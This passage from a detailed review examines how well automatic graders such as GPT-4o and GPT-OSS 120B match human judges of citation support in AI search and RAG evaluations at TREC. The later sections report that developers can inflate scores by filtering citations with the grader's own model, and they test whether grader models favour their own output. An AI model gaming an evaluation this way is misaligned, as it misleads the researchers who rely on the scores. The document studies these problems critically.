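The two sets used different queries, and the second may have been easier to grade. GPT-4o chose full support for 46% of pairs in the first set and 49% in the second, and no support for 18% and 19%. These similar shares give little sign that the second set was easier, but they don't prove that the pairs were equally hard.

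GPT-4o's label may also have swayed the graders. One-step disagreements, such as full versus partial support, fell from 36.6% of pairs to 20.4%, while disagreements between full and no support barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.6%. The graders seem to have overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was badly wrong and accepted its label in close cases. Agreement would rise whether the label made them notice something they would have missed or they accepted it because that was easier when they were unsure.

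*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions on 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to quotes from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a model, while a control group labelled the same quotes without help. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but workers felt more confident and often accepted them, which changed the overall mix of labels. When the researchers scored the model against the assisted labels, its measured performance rose significantly.

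Identifying topics in text is more subjective than checking a citation, so the effect at TREC could be smaller. It could also grow as grading goes on. Annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) at first questioned a model's topic suggestions but became more comfortable with them over time.

The 72% therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4o grades well, because its labels may have influenced the answer key. A better experiment would randomly show or hide GPT-4o's label for the same pairs. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) lists the support labels among the track's data, so another team could have new graders label the 14 queries from scratch and see how many labels change.

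### Similar rankings from different labels

GPT-4o and the graders often chose different labels, but their labels ranked the submissions in much the same order. Thakur and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of submission pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1. On the 22 queries graded from scratch, tau was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall.

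The published scores reproduce the 0.884 if one submission, called webis-manual, is left out. Most of its human labels appear to be missing, since the table of human scores lists an average of 1.68 sentences per answer for it and the GPT-4o table lists 14.14. Among the other 44 submissions there are 946 pairs, and the two rankings reverse about 55 of them:

tau = (891 − 55) / 946 = 0.884

The rankings are similar partly because GPT-4o gave all 44 submissions higher precision than the human graders did, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the order. The order could change where the increases differed. For example, the graders scored listgalore_gpt4o above neuragfix (0.610 to 0.569), but GPT-4o scored neuragfix higher (0.737 to 0.699).

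Averaging over a submission's citations removes much of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4o gave each citation an average of 0.11 more credit than the human grader did, and the difference had a standard deviation of about 0.39. Each submission had about 150 labelled citations. If the disagreements were independent, the random part of the gap in a submission's score would have a standard deviation of 0.39/√150, or about 0.03. That is small compared with the range of the human scores, which run from about 0.1 to 0.79.

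A single answer has only about seven labelled citations, so the same calculation gives 0.15. This helps explain why tau was 0.47 for precision when Thakur and colleagues compared the scores of individual answers. GPT-4o could rank the submissions fairly well and still be unreliable for judging whether a particular answer had good citations.

When graders saw GPT-4o's label, more of their individual labels matched it, but tau for whole submissions was lower, at 0.792 and 0.822. This may be because averages over the 14 queries in this condition are noisier than averages over the 22 in the other.

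### Regrading 537 disagreements

When a human grader and GPT-4o disagree, either could be wrong. Thakur and colleagues drew about 15 disagreements at random from each query, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also labelled them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Original grading | Regrader matched GPT-4o | Regrader matched NIST's grader | Matched neither |
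| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| With GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

In the from-scratch cases, the regrader's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with NIST's graders. In the other condition, its kappas were 0.27 and 0.07.

These kappas aren't comparable with the 0.33 for all the labels, because the sample contains only cases where GPT-4o and NIST's graders disagreed. Judging by the from-scratch percentages, the kappa between GPT-4o and NIST's graders in this sample would be about −0.4. The regrader's two scores also depend on each other, since a label that matches GPT-4o's can't match NIST's.

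The match rates can also mislead, because GPT-4o had chosen partial support in about 55% of the from-scratch disagreements and the graders in about 29%. Someone who answered "partial" every time without reading anything would match GPT-4o about 55% of the time and the graders about 29%, close to the regrader's match rates. Kappa corrects for this and would be 0 for such a person, so the regrader's kappa of 0.29 with GPT-4o does show some real agreement.

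The gap between GPT-4o and the graders would also be smaller across all the labels. Only 44% of the from-scratch pairs were disagreements, so a lead of 20 percentage points among them becomes about 9 points overall. The regrader could have agreed with NIST's graders on at most about 70% of all pairs, which is the 56% where the grader and GPT-4o matched plus 31% of the other 44%. This maximum assumes the regrader would have accepted every matching label. Nobody regraded the matching labels, so any mistakes that people and GPT-4o shared would have gone unnoticed.

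With about 330 from-scratch pairs in the sample, a 20-point lead is too large to be explained by which pairs were chosen, but it could still reflect who regraded them. The regrader labeled half of the 537 pairs as full support, while NIST's graders had labeled 47% of them as no support and each model had labeled about half as partial support. GPT-4o's label was the higher one in 70% of the from-scratch disagreements, so a lenient regrader would tend to agree with it, and an equally careful but strict one might not.

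In the conference version, Thakur and colleagues call the regrader an expert, but one expert can't show whether a disputed sentence has a right answer. The result does show that a NIST label isn't automatically correct. To show that GPT-4o's labels are better, the study would need several regraders, preferably giving written reasons for their grades.

Llama's labels are weaker evidence. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with NIST's graders in the from-scratch cases, but both models chose partial support for about half the pairs. They may agree simply because both tend to choose the middle label.

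### Mistakes by graders and by GPT-4o

Some of the human labels were wrong. One answer about Taylor Swift's relationships stated that her first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". NIST's grader labeled the citation "no support", while GPT-4o correctly labeled it "full support".

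Thakur and colleagues attribute such errors to careless reading. Graders sometimes overlooked information in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though passages were only about ten sentences long. They also occasionally graded a claim as fully supported when the passage contained no evidence for it, perhaps because they relied on memory.

The mistakes attributed to GPT-4o are less clear-cut. Another sentence claimed that people had cited Swift's youth and inexperience as factors in her relationships, and that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of her naivety. The passage says that the age gap with John Mayer strained that relationship and that she felt her naivety had been taken advantage of. The human grader chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial, which Thakur and colleagues count as GPT-4o's error. But the printed part of the passage mentions only one such partner, so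 partial support seems at least as reasonable.

The study describes three other kinds of error by GPT-4o. It could confuse similar terms, such as police and security specialists. It could miss a claim at the end of a sentence and label the support full too readily. It also labelled some passages partial support when they were on the same theme as the sentence but didn't back any of it. This last error probably accounts for some of the 15.1% of pairs that GPT-4o labelled partial and NIST's graders labelled none. The study doesn't count each kind of error, so we can't tell how many of those pairs were GPT-4o's mistakes and how many were the graders' oversights.

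### Whether GPT-4o could replace the graders

Thakur and colleagues suggest that language models "can be a reliable alternative" for grading support. A similar conclusion about relevance labels, which record whether a passage is useful for a query, had already caused a dispute. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared people with an automatic grader called UMBRELA on the same TREC track. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading for measuring submissions' overall performance, and found no obvious benefit from showing people its labels.

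Clarke and Dietz (2024) responded to an early version of that study in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that a high tau across all submissions can be misleading, because very bad systems are easy to tell apart from good ones. For relevance, tau was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the 20 best submissions, where the graders and UMBRELA ranked 24% of pairs in opposite orders. Weak agreement at the top is a serious weakness because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

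GPT-4o's support scores do better on this test. Among the 20 submissions with the highest human precision, the published GPT-4o scores reverse the human order of 25 of the 190 pairs (13%), for a tau of about 0.74. That is still well below 0.884. With only 22 queries, we also can't be confident about small differences between the best systems.

A second objection is that developers can use the grader inside their own systems. Clarke and Dietz describe a team that tried to exploit automatic relevance grading by having GPT-4o judge and rank the passages. Its submission came fifth under automatic grading and 28th under human grading. Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Scores from human graders improved, but tau between the human and automatic rankings fell to 0.63, and it was negative among the top five systems.

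The same thing could happen with citations. If a developer removed every citation that GPT-4o didn't label as full support, GPT-4o's precision score would rise from 0.64 to 1.00. Based on the from-scratch table, NIST's graders would give the remaining citations full support 66% of the time, partial support 21% and no support 13%, so their score would rise from 0.53 to only 0.77. GPT-4o's score would therefore exaggerate the improvement. The TREC 2024 results probably understate this problem if few teams had filtered their citations this way.

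Clarke and Dietz also worry that models favour the output of similar models, and they cite evidence that automatic graders prefer search systems built on language models. The support scores allow a rough test of this worry, because the organisers entered matching baselines with GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+, and another team entered matching versions with GPT-4o and Llama. Each pair has scores from both grading conditions, which makes four comparisons. In three of them, switching from human grading to GPT-4o raised the GPT-4o version's score less than the other version's. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that GPT-4o favoured its own writing.

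In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects more generally that any answer key sets a ceiling on measured performance, because a system that is better than the key loses marks wherever the two differ. If GPT-4o writes the key, the scores can't show that a system understands a passage better than GPT-4o does. Soboroff, who works at NIST and later co-authored the conference version of the support study, accepts that human labels set a ceiling too, but regards human performance as the proper goal.

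Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can judge what is useful to people. This argument seems weaker for support than for relevance, because relevance depends on what a person wants to know, while support depends mostly on what two texts mean. NIST's graders sometimes missed evidence in the text they were given, and a reliable model could judge those cases better. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) points out that a company can change its model at any time without telling researchers, a practical problem that applies equally to both tasks.

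The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* again found similar rankings with a different model. However, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) still list circular evaluation and models' preference for their own output as unresolved concerns in *Auto-Judge*.

The 2024 evidence justifies using GPT-4o to rank many systems roughly by average support, provided that their developers haven't tuned them to get high grades from it. It doesn't justify using GPT-4o alone to estimate how many citations are unsupported. On the pairs that people graded from scratch, GPT-4o labeled 18% unsupported and the human graders labeled 35% unsupported, and the regrading was too limited to show which figure is closer to the truth.

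People and models could also share the work. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) argues that models should help researchers make better use of graders' limited time, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes sending people the cases where a model has low confidence. For citations, a simple version would have people grade only the pairs that GPT-4o labels partial. These made up 36% of the from-scratch pairs at TREC, and replacing their GPT-4o labels with human ones would have raised agreement with fully human grading from 56% to 80%. The overall score would still have been 0.61, instead of the 0.53 from fully human grading, because GPT-4o gave full support to many citations that the graders marked lower. People would therefore also need to check a sample of its full-support labels.

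## Using automatic graders in place of people

Researchers have used three kinds of automatic grader, which differ in how they handle partial support. GPT-4o, used at TREC 2024, is one example of an automatic grader. Newer models now do much of the grading.

### Three kinds of automatic grader

The sentence about Macquarie Island shows the differences. Its cited page supports the claim that the island is Australia's most humid place but not the claim about its location.

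A similarity grader measures how closely the statement matches the passage. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It finds the closest word in the passage for each word in the statement, then averages how similar the pairs are. "Humid" and "Macquarie Island" would match closely and "Tasmania" probably wouldn't, so the score should be in the middle. BARTScore, another similarity grader, measures how likely a language model would be to generate the statement when given the passage.

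Neither method tests what the passage claims. The NASA page about Webb's first confirmed exoplanet would probably score well against a sentence about Webb's first photograph of an exoplanet, because nearly all the words match.

An entailment grader tests whether the passage implies the statement. Developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second. AutoAIS, a model with 11 billion parameters, takes its name from Rashkin and colleagues' "attributable to identified sources" test. It answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and researchers use the probability of a 1 as its score. An entailment grader has no natural way to record partial support. The page about Macquarie Island does not imply the whole sentence, so the right answer is 0, the same as for a page about something else entirely.

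The third kind is a general language model. The researcher writes a prompt that gives the three definitions, the statement and the passage, and asks for a label. The model needs no special training, and the prompt can define partial support directly. But the labels can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.

### The 2024 comparison

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues tested all three kinds on the 12,681 graded pairs from the 2023 audit. Most of the graders could read only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a typical web page, so the researchers cut each page into chunks of up to 150 words.

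Most of these graders produce a score instead of a label, so the study used ROC-AUC to measure how well the scores separate two labels at a time. For full and no support, ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen citation with full support scores higher than a randomly chosen one with no support, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Grader | Kind | Full vs none | Full vs partial | Partial vs none |
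| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAIS | Entailment | 92.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| BERTScore | Similarity | 91.6 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5, scoring 0, 1 or 2 | Prompted model | 57.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5, scoring anywhere from 0 to 1 | Prompted model | 54.8 | 54.1 | 51.6 |

AutoAIS was the best of the nine graders overall, but about a quarter of the time it scored a citation that gave no support above one that gave partial support. BERTScore made that mistake less often but was worse at telling full support from partial support. These results fit how the two graders work. BERTScore measures similarity, and a partially supporting passage shares more words with the statement than an irrelevant one does. AutoAIS checks whether a passage implies the whole statement, and neither of those passages does.

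Even these figures somewhat overstate the graders' performance, because ROC-AUC measures only whether scores are in the right order, and assigning three labels also requires choosing two cut-off points. On the other hand, some of the human labels may be wrong, since the label counts in this dataset don't match the audit's published results. If some "no support" pairs really had support, every grader would look worse than it was.

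Zhang and colleagues describe three of AutoAIS's failures. The human grader had marked the statement about performance-enhancing drugs as fully supported, but AutoAIS gave it 0.055, perhaps because it saw only one chunk of the page. AutoAIS gave 0.0004 to the sentence about love and ownership, which the human grader had marked as partially supported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the sentence containing two separate claims, but AutoAIS may have been right. In the third case, AutoAIS gave a middling score to the passage about carpal tunnel syndrome, which didn't support its statement.

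GPT-3.5's results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that one old model did badly with two particular prompts, and later models have done much better than chance. GPT-4o's kappa with NIST's graders was 0.33 at TREC 2024, and newer models have matched people more closely on some tasks and can read far more text at once. But these later tests use different data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from easier pairs.

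### GPT-OSS 120B at TREC 2025

The 2025 RAG track used GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. This avoids one problem with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could change without the researchers knowing. Both NIST's graders and GPT-OSS labelled answers to 17 queries.

The published scores cover 55 submissions that both GPT-OSS and human graders assessed. The two ranked the submissions in much the same order on weighted recall, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.84. Among the 20 submissions that people scored highest, tau falls to about 0.72. GPT-4o's rankings showed a similar drop the year before.

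GPT-OSS also gave every one of the 55 submissions a higher score than people did, but the size of the increase varied widely:

| Submission | NIST's graders | GPT-OSS 120B | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

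The increase varies between systems, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. People scored nugget-generation 0.29 higher than lg_nt_q4d12l3_c, but GPT-OSS's scores for the two differed by only 0.03. A developer who relied on GPT-OSS would conclude that the two systems cite about equally well.

Systems with low scores have more room to gain, but that can't fully explain the differences in their gains. People gave lg_nt_q4d12l3_c and rag25_qwen3_20_ag nearly the same score, but GPT-OSS raised one by 0.31 and the other by 0.05. Some systems may cite many passages that are on topic but don't support the claim, and automatic graders tend to accept such passages. Regrading a sample from those two submissions would test this and show whether NIST's graders had been too strict.

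The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* calls GPT-OSS "a reliable surrogate for manual evaluation at the run level", meaning for a system's average over all queries. That is fair for the overall ranking of systems, but too generous if "reliable" means that the scores themselves are right or that GPT-OSS can tell which of two closely matched good systems is better.

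### RAGTIME's missing labels

After the error in sending out work at RAGTIME, GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 labels behind the track's "human" scores, or almost a third.

To check the grader, the organisers had GPT-5 Mini label a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, the grader's precision was 0.815, meaning that people had also called 81.5% of the pairs it labelled supported. Its recall was 0.814, meaning that it found 81.4% of the pairs people had called supported.

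If half the sample was fully supported, GPT-5 Mini matched the human grades on about 81% of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. The organisers themselves checked a small sample of the human labels and report similar agreement. GPT-5 Mini may therefore have agreed with the graders about as well as another person would have.

Precision would be lower on a set with a smaller share of fully supported pairs. If only 30% of pairs were fully supported and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would still find 81% of those pairs, but it would also wrongly accept 18.5% of the other 70%. Its precision would fall to about 65%, so about a third of the citations it accepted would not fully support their claims.

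To test how much the filled labels mattered, the organisers also calculated the scores with every missing pair counted as supported, and again with every missing pair counted as unsupported. For sentence support, the ranking with GPT-5 Mini's labels had a tau of 0.91 with the ranking that counted missing pairs as unsupported, but only 0.48 with the one that counted them as supported. They conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict.

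In the 1,000-pair check, though, GPT-5 Mini was neither strict nor lenient. Its precision and recall were equal, which means it called pairs supported exactly as often as people did. The missing pairs may really have had worse citations. The simplest way to find out would be for people to grade a few hundred of them.

RAGTIME's other automatic grader, Auto-ARGUE, used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and was much more generous. It gave the organisers' text-extracting system 0.77 for sentence support, compared with 0.55 on the mostly human labels. Across submissions, the two sets of sentence support scores had a tau of 0.66. Some of the gap could come from GPT-5 Mini's labels, if those were too strict. Still, the track's two automatic graders seem to have differed from people in opposite directions, or at least by very different amounts, so a researcher can't simply assume that language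 models are lenient and adjust scores down.

### Clinical claims with short quotes

The best agreement on three levels of support comes from *Verifiable by Construction*, the 2026 study of clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotes. Its grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was given only the question, the claim and the quotes. The researchers sampled each verdict three times and took the majority, which removes some of the randomness in a model's answers.

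Two people labelled 70 pairs without seeing the model's labels. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each person, and 0.85 between the two people. By this measure, the model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

The model disagreed with one person on six pairs and with the other on eight, and in every case it chose the lower label. This is the opposite of what happened at TREC. With half credit for partial support, the sample would score 0.64 on the model's labels and 0.69 and 0.71 on the two people's labels.

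Short quotes probably explain much of the high agreement. The average quote was about 110 to 210 characters long, depending on which model chose it, whereas TREC's extracts are typically 500 to 1,000 characters. A grader with only one or two sentences to read can't overlook evidence at the end of a passage, which was a common human error at TREC 2024. The two human graders also co-wrote the study, so they presumably understood the labels the same way as whoever wrote the prompt.

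Balancing the sample had little effect on kappa. Of all 7,049 claims with usable quotes, the model graded 55% as fully supported, 43% as partially supported and 2% as neither. Reweighting the sample to match these proportions gives kappas of about 0.88 and 0.85, slightly higher than the published ones.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Both people agreed with all 30 of the model's full-support labels, but a grader that got 10% of such labels wrong would still have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. The lowest group had only ten pairs, too few to estimate how often the model wrongly rejects a citation.

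The study also ran two other graders on the full set of claims. GPT-5 Mini had a kappa of 0.79 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Grok 4.3 had a kappa of 0.65 with it. These figures measure agreement between models, so they don't show which grader is right. GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek had also written some of the answers, so their grades can be used to check whether a model grades its own claims more leniently. GPT-5 Mini graded 77% of its own claims as fully supported, and DeepSeek graded 79% of the same claims that way, so GPT-5 Mini was not more lenient with its own claims. DeepSeek graded 60% of its own claims as fully supported, compared with 56% when GPT-5 Mini graded them, but DeepSeek was also more lenient than GPT-5 Mini with most of the other models.

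### Longer sources and different human graders

Agreement was much lower in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which tested an automatic grader on long answers to research questions. Fifteen researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with the grader 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader marked the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. The grader must therefore have marked about 22 percentage points more of the claims as fully supported than the researchers did.

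Some of the disagreement came from claims by Elicit, an AI research assistant, which the researchers often found confusing. Agreement rose to 75% without them. But an evaluation has to grade confusing claims too, and when a model confidently labels a sentence that experts can't interpret, the label makes a problem with the answer harder to notice.

The choice of human grader can also change how good a model looks. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two people, with every claim labeled either supported or unsupported. The models agreed with one person on 90% to 95% of 101 claims and with the other on 80% to 90% of 102 different claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second person had accepted. The study attributes this to the model being stricter about overstatement, so a stricter person might have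 agreed with it more often.

Measured agreement can also depend on the scoring rule. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of citations in Chinese legal research reports, found a kappa of 0.82 between a model and an expert on labels and 0.87 on the scores those labels produce. Agreement on scores is higher because some labels earn the same number of points. A source that a report represents consistently gets the same points as one it represents with a minor omission, so confusing the two doesn't change the score. Under TREC's weights, however, confusing full and partial support always changes the score by half a point. Researchers who report agreement on scores should therefore report it on labels too.

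### When the system and the grader use similar models

The GPT-4o figures from TREC 2024 suggested that an automatic grader would overrate a system that filtered its citations with the same model.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested this with their own report-writing system. When they filtered its citations with the same model and instructions that the automatic grader used, its citation support score rose by 18–20%. At RAGTIME, a version with this kind of filtering scored 0.99, compared with 0.83 without it. The filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the grader's scores no longer distinguished them.

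Human graders in the 2025 RAG track did distinguish between versions of the same system, giving them weighted precision scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The comparison with the automatic scores is imperfect because the two tracks used different queries and scoring rules, but a near-perfect automatic score didn't mean that the citations were near perfect.

Filtering can still improve an answer. One member of the team compared two reports and found the citations in the filtered one more faithful. Dietz and colleagues recommend that future systems adopt citation filtering, and changing the grader makes more sense than banning the filter. Three of the team's submissions to the RAG track have published support scores from both people and GPT-OSS 120B, a model the filter did not use. GPT-OSS ranked the three in the same order as people did, at 0.75, 0.78 and 0.90.

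This can happen without any intent to cheat, since developers may choose the same popular model as the organisers or write similar instructions after reading the same papers. Dietz and colleagues suggest blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems without access to the grading instructions or the answer key. This makes results harder for outsiders to reproduce while the evaluation is running, though organisers could publish everything once they retire the test.

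### How to validate an automatic grader

Researchers who want to use an automatic grader should first compare its grades with people's on the kind of text it will be grading. Good results on short clinical quotes are weak evidence that a model can grade whole web pages.

The first step is to run the grader on every pair of claim and citation and draw a random sample from each of its three labels, because a simple random sample could contain very few pairs with the rarest label. At least two people should grade each sampled pair without seeing the automatic label, and a third can settle disagreements. The grader can then be judged against how often the first two people agree.

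The next step is to publish the full table of human and automatic labels. Suppose a grader has labelled 10,000 pairs, 6,000 as full support, 3,000 as partial and 1,000 as none, and people check 200 from each group:

| Automatic label | Human: full | Human: partial | Human: none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 160 | 30 | 10 |
| Partial | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| None | 4 | 26 | 170 |

The grader's full labels are correct 80% of the time, its partial labels 50% and its none labels 85%. Overall agreement, weighted by the size of each group, is 71.5%, which doesn't show how unreliable the partial labels are.

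The same table shows whether the grader is lenient and by how much. People would give no support to 5% of the 6,000 full pairs, 30% of the 3,000 partial pairs and 85% of the 1,000 none pairs:

0.05 × 6,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 2,050

The grader found 1,000 unsupported citations, but the true number is probably about twice that. Correction lowers the rate of full support from 60% to 54%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. People had to label only 600 pairs, instead of 10,000, to get these estimates.

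This correction is safe only for the collection as a whole. To compare systems, researchers need to sample each one separately, because a grader can be far more lenient with one system than another, as GPT-OSS was. If they can't sample every system, they should at least check those whose ranking matters most and be wary of any that filter their citations with a model similar to the grader.

Anyone who uses the sample to improve the prompt needs a new sample to test the result, since a prompt tuned on 600 pairs will perform better on them than on new ones. The grader also needs another check if the model version, the kind of source or the definition of partial support changes.

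## What the grades show about AI search engines and research agents

People graded the citations in the 2023 audit, so its results don't depend on how lenient an automatic grader was. But the AI search engines it tested have since changed, so the results don't describe any that people can use today.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues drew the audit's 1,450 queries from 12 sources. Seven were sets of 100 old Google searches, sorted by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers, such as a paragraph, a list or a table. The other five had 150 queries each: essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, debate questions written by a language model, keyword searches based on wikiHow titles, and two sets of questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. For one Reddit set, the researchers submitted each question as soon as someone posted it, so that a search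 engine couldn't find the finished thread and copy it.

The 34 graders also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
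| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The audit's headline figures, 51.5% and 74.5%, are plain averages of the four systems. The first is recall, the share of sentences with full support. No system in the table scored close to 51.5%, so the figure doesn't describe AI search in 2023 generally. YouChat left most of its statements without a citation and pulled the average down. The other three averaged 65.0%, so their users could have checked about two sentences in three.

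NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them. Declining hard queries could make a system's citations look better, though Liu and colleagues found no sign that it did.

The audit reports a precision of 74.5%, but only 63.6% of the 12,681 claim-citation pairs that Zhang and colleagues took from it have full or partial support.

Averaging can't easily explain the gap. A pooled figure can fall below the plain average because it gives more weight to systems with more citations. But three of the four systems had a precision of at least 72%, so pooling would give 63.6% only if nearly all the citations came from YouChat, which seldom cited anything, or if long answers had much worse citations than short ones.

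The data are a likelier cause. The smaller set released from the audit, with 11,037 pairs, does fit the headline figure. In it, 9,942 pairs have full or partial support, compared with 8,061 in the larger set. If the larger set contains the smaller one, at least 1,881 pairs must have gone from some support to none. This would fit the earlier guess that Zhang and colleagues lost some labels while processing the pages. The 63.6% is therefore a weak reason to doubt the audit's precision figure.

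### Factual questions and essay questions

The systems did much better on some queries than on others. The table compares Google searches that have a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, such as "what is the queen of spain's name", with All Souls essay questions, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"

| System | Recall, factual | Recall, essay | Precision, factual | Precision, essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
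| Bing Chat | 72.1% | 55.6% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| NeevaAI | 75.0% | 55.3% | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| perplexity.ai | 84.9% | 63.0% | 83.8% | 61.7% |
| YouChat | 31.6% | 3.2% | 75.7% | 51.1% |
| Average | 65.9% | 44.3% | 81.5% | 67.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on whether the search finds a page that directly answers the query. If the search finds no such page, the system fills the answer with statements that no citation supports.

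Recall seems to depend more on whether some page already contains the answer than on whether the question is about facts or opinions. "How many grammys does beyonce have without destiny's child" is a factual question, but a system may have to combine several facts from tables to answer it. Average recall on queries of this type was 47.1%, almost the same as on debate questions (47.9%). Sentence length may also affect recall, since essay answers could have longer sentences with more claims to support.

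Average recall also depends on the mix of queries. More than half of the audit's queries came from sources other than Google searches. If the audit had used only the simplest factual searches, the average would have been about 66% instead of 51.5%.

### Whether useful answers have worse citations

In their audit, Liu and colleagues report that answers that seem more helpful often have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision.

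This correlation can be reproduced from the table of four systems, so it rests on only four points. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness, YouChat had the reverse, and the other two were in between. If usefulness and precision were unrelated, a correlation this strong, in either direction, would still appear about one time in 20. The usefulness scores also range only from 4.34 to 4.62.

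Each system's citations tended to be more precise on the kinds of query where its answers seemed more useful. Across the 12 query sources in the audit's tables, the correlation between average usefulness and average precision is 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.68 for YouChat and 0.77 for perplexity.ai. This may be because simple factual questions are easier both to answer well and to cite well.

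The two results are compatible because one compares systems and the other compares kinds of query. But together they rule out the general claim that a helpful answer is likely to have bad citations. Neither result compares individual answers, but the released annotations include a usefulness rating and citation labels for each answer, so other researchers could test the claim directly.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern across systems to copying. Text copied from a source is supported by that source even when it doesn't answer the question, as in Bing Chat's reply about evolution. A system that strays from its sources has more freedom to write a relevant answer, but is also more likely to make unsupported claims.

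To test this, they used BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, to compare supported statements with the sentences that graders had copied out as evidence. Bing Chat scored 44.1, NeevaAI 30.0, YouChat 28.6 and perplexity.ai 22.3. The explanation is convincing for Bing Chat, which clearly copied the most, but less so for the others. Perplexity.ai copied least but had the second-highest precision, and YouChat copied about as much as NeevaAI but had worse citations and a higher usefulness rating.

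### Support and coverage at TREC 2025

TREC's 2025 RAG track measured how many of the essential facts an answer contained, which is more definite than how useful the answer seems, since that is partly a matter of taste. Models listed facts from relevant documents for each query, and NIST's graders edited the list. For 20 submissions, people also judged whether each answer fully stated each essential fact.

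The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* gives both these coverage scores and support scores from NIST's graders. Here are seven of the 20 submissions, with weighted recall as the support score:

| Submission | Team | Essential facts covered | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no-llm-refined | WING-II | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | WING-II | 0.18 | 0.69 |
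| wingii-v3-gpt | WING-II | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | IDACCS | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | IDACCS | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Kun-Third | RMIT-IR | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| e5_monot5_searchR1 | uogTr | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The submission with the best support score had very reliable citations but came last in coverage, with answers that contained only 6% of the essential facts. Kun-Third had the best coverage, but its support score was less than half the top score.

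The name "no-llm-refined" suggests that the team assembled at least part of the answer without a language model, perhaps by extracting text. If so, this would be another case where copying raises support but lowers relevance. Among the submissions from each of the two teams with several entries in the table, support also falls as coverage rises.

Across all 20 submissions, however, coverage and support are hardly related. Their correlation is about −0.14, or about +0.14 without the submission no-llm-refined. Some submissions, such as e5_monot5_searchR1, did badly on both. The comparison is also slightly imprecise, because the coverage scores come from 22 queries and the support scores from 17, and graders checked only the first citation in each sentence.

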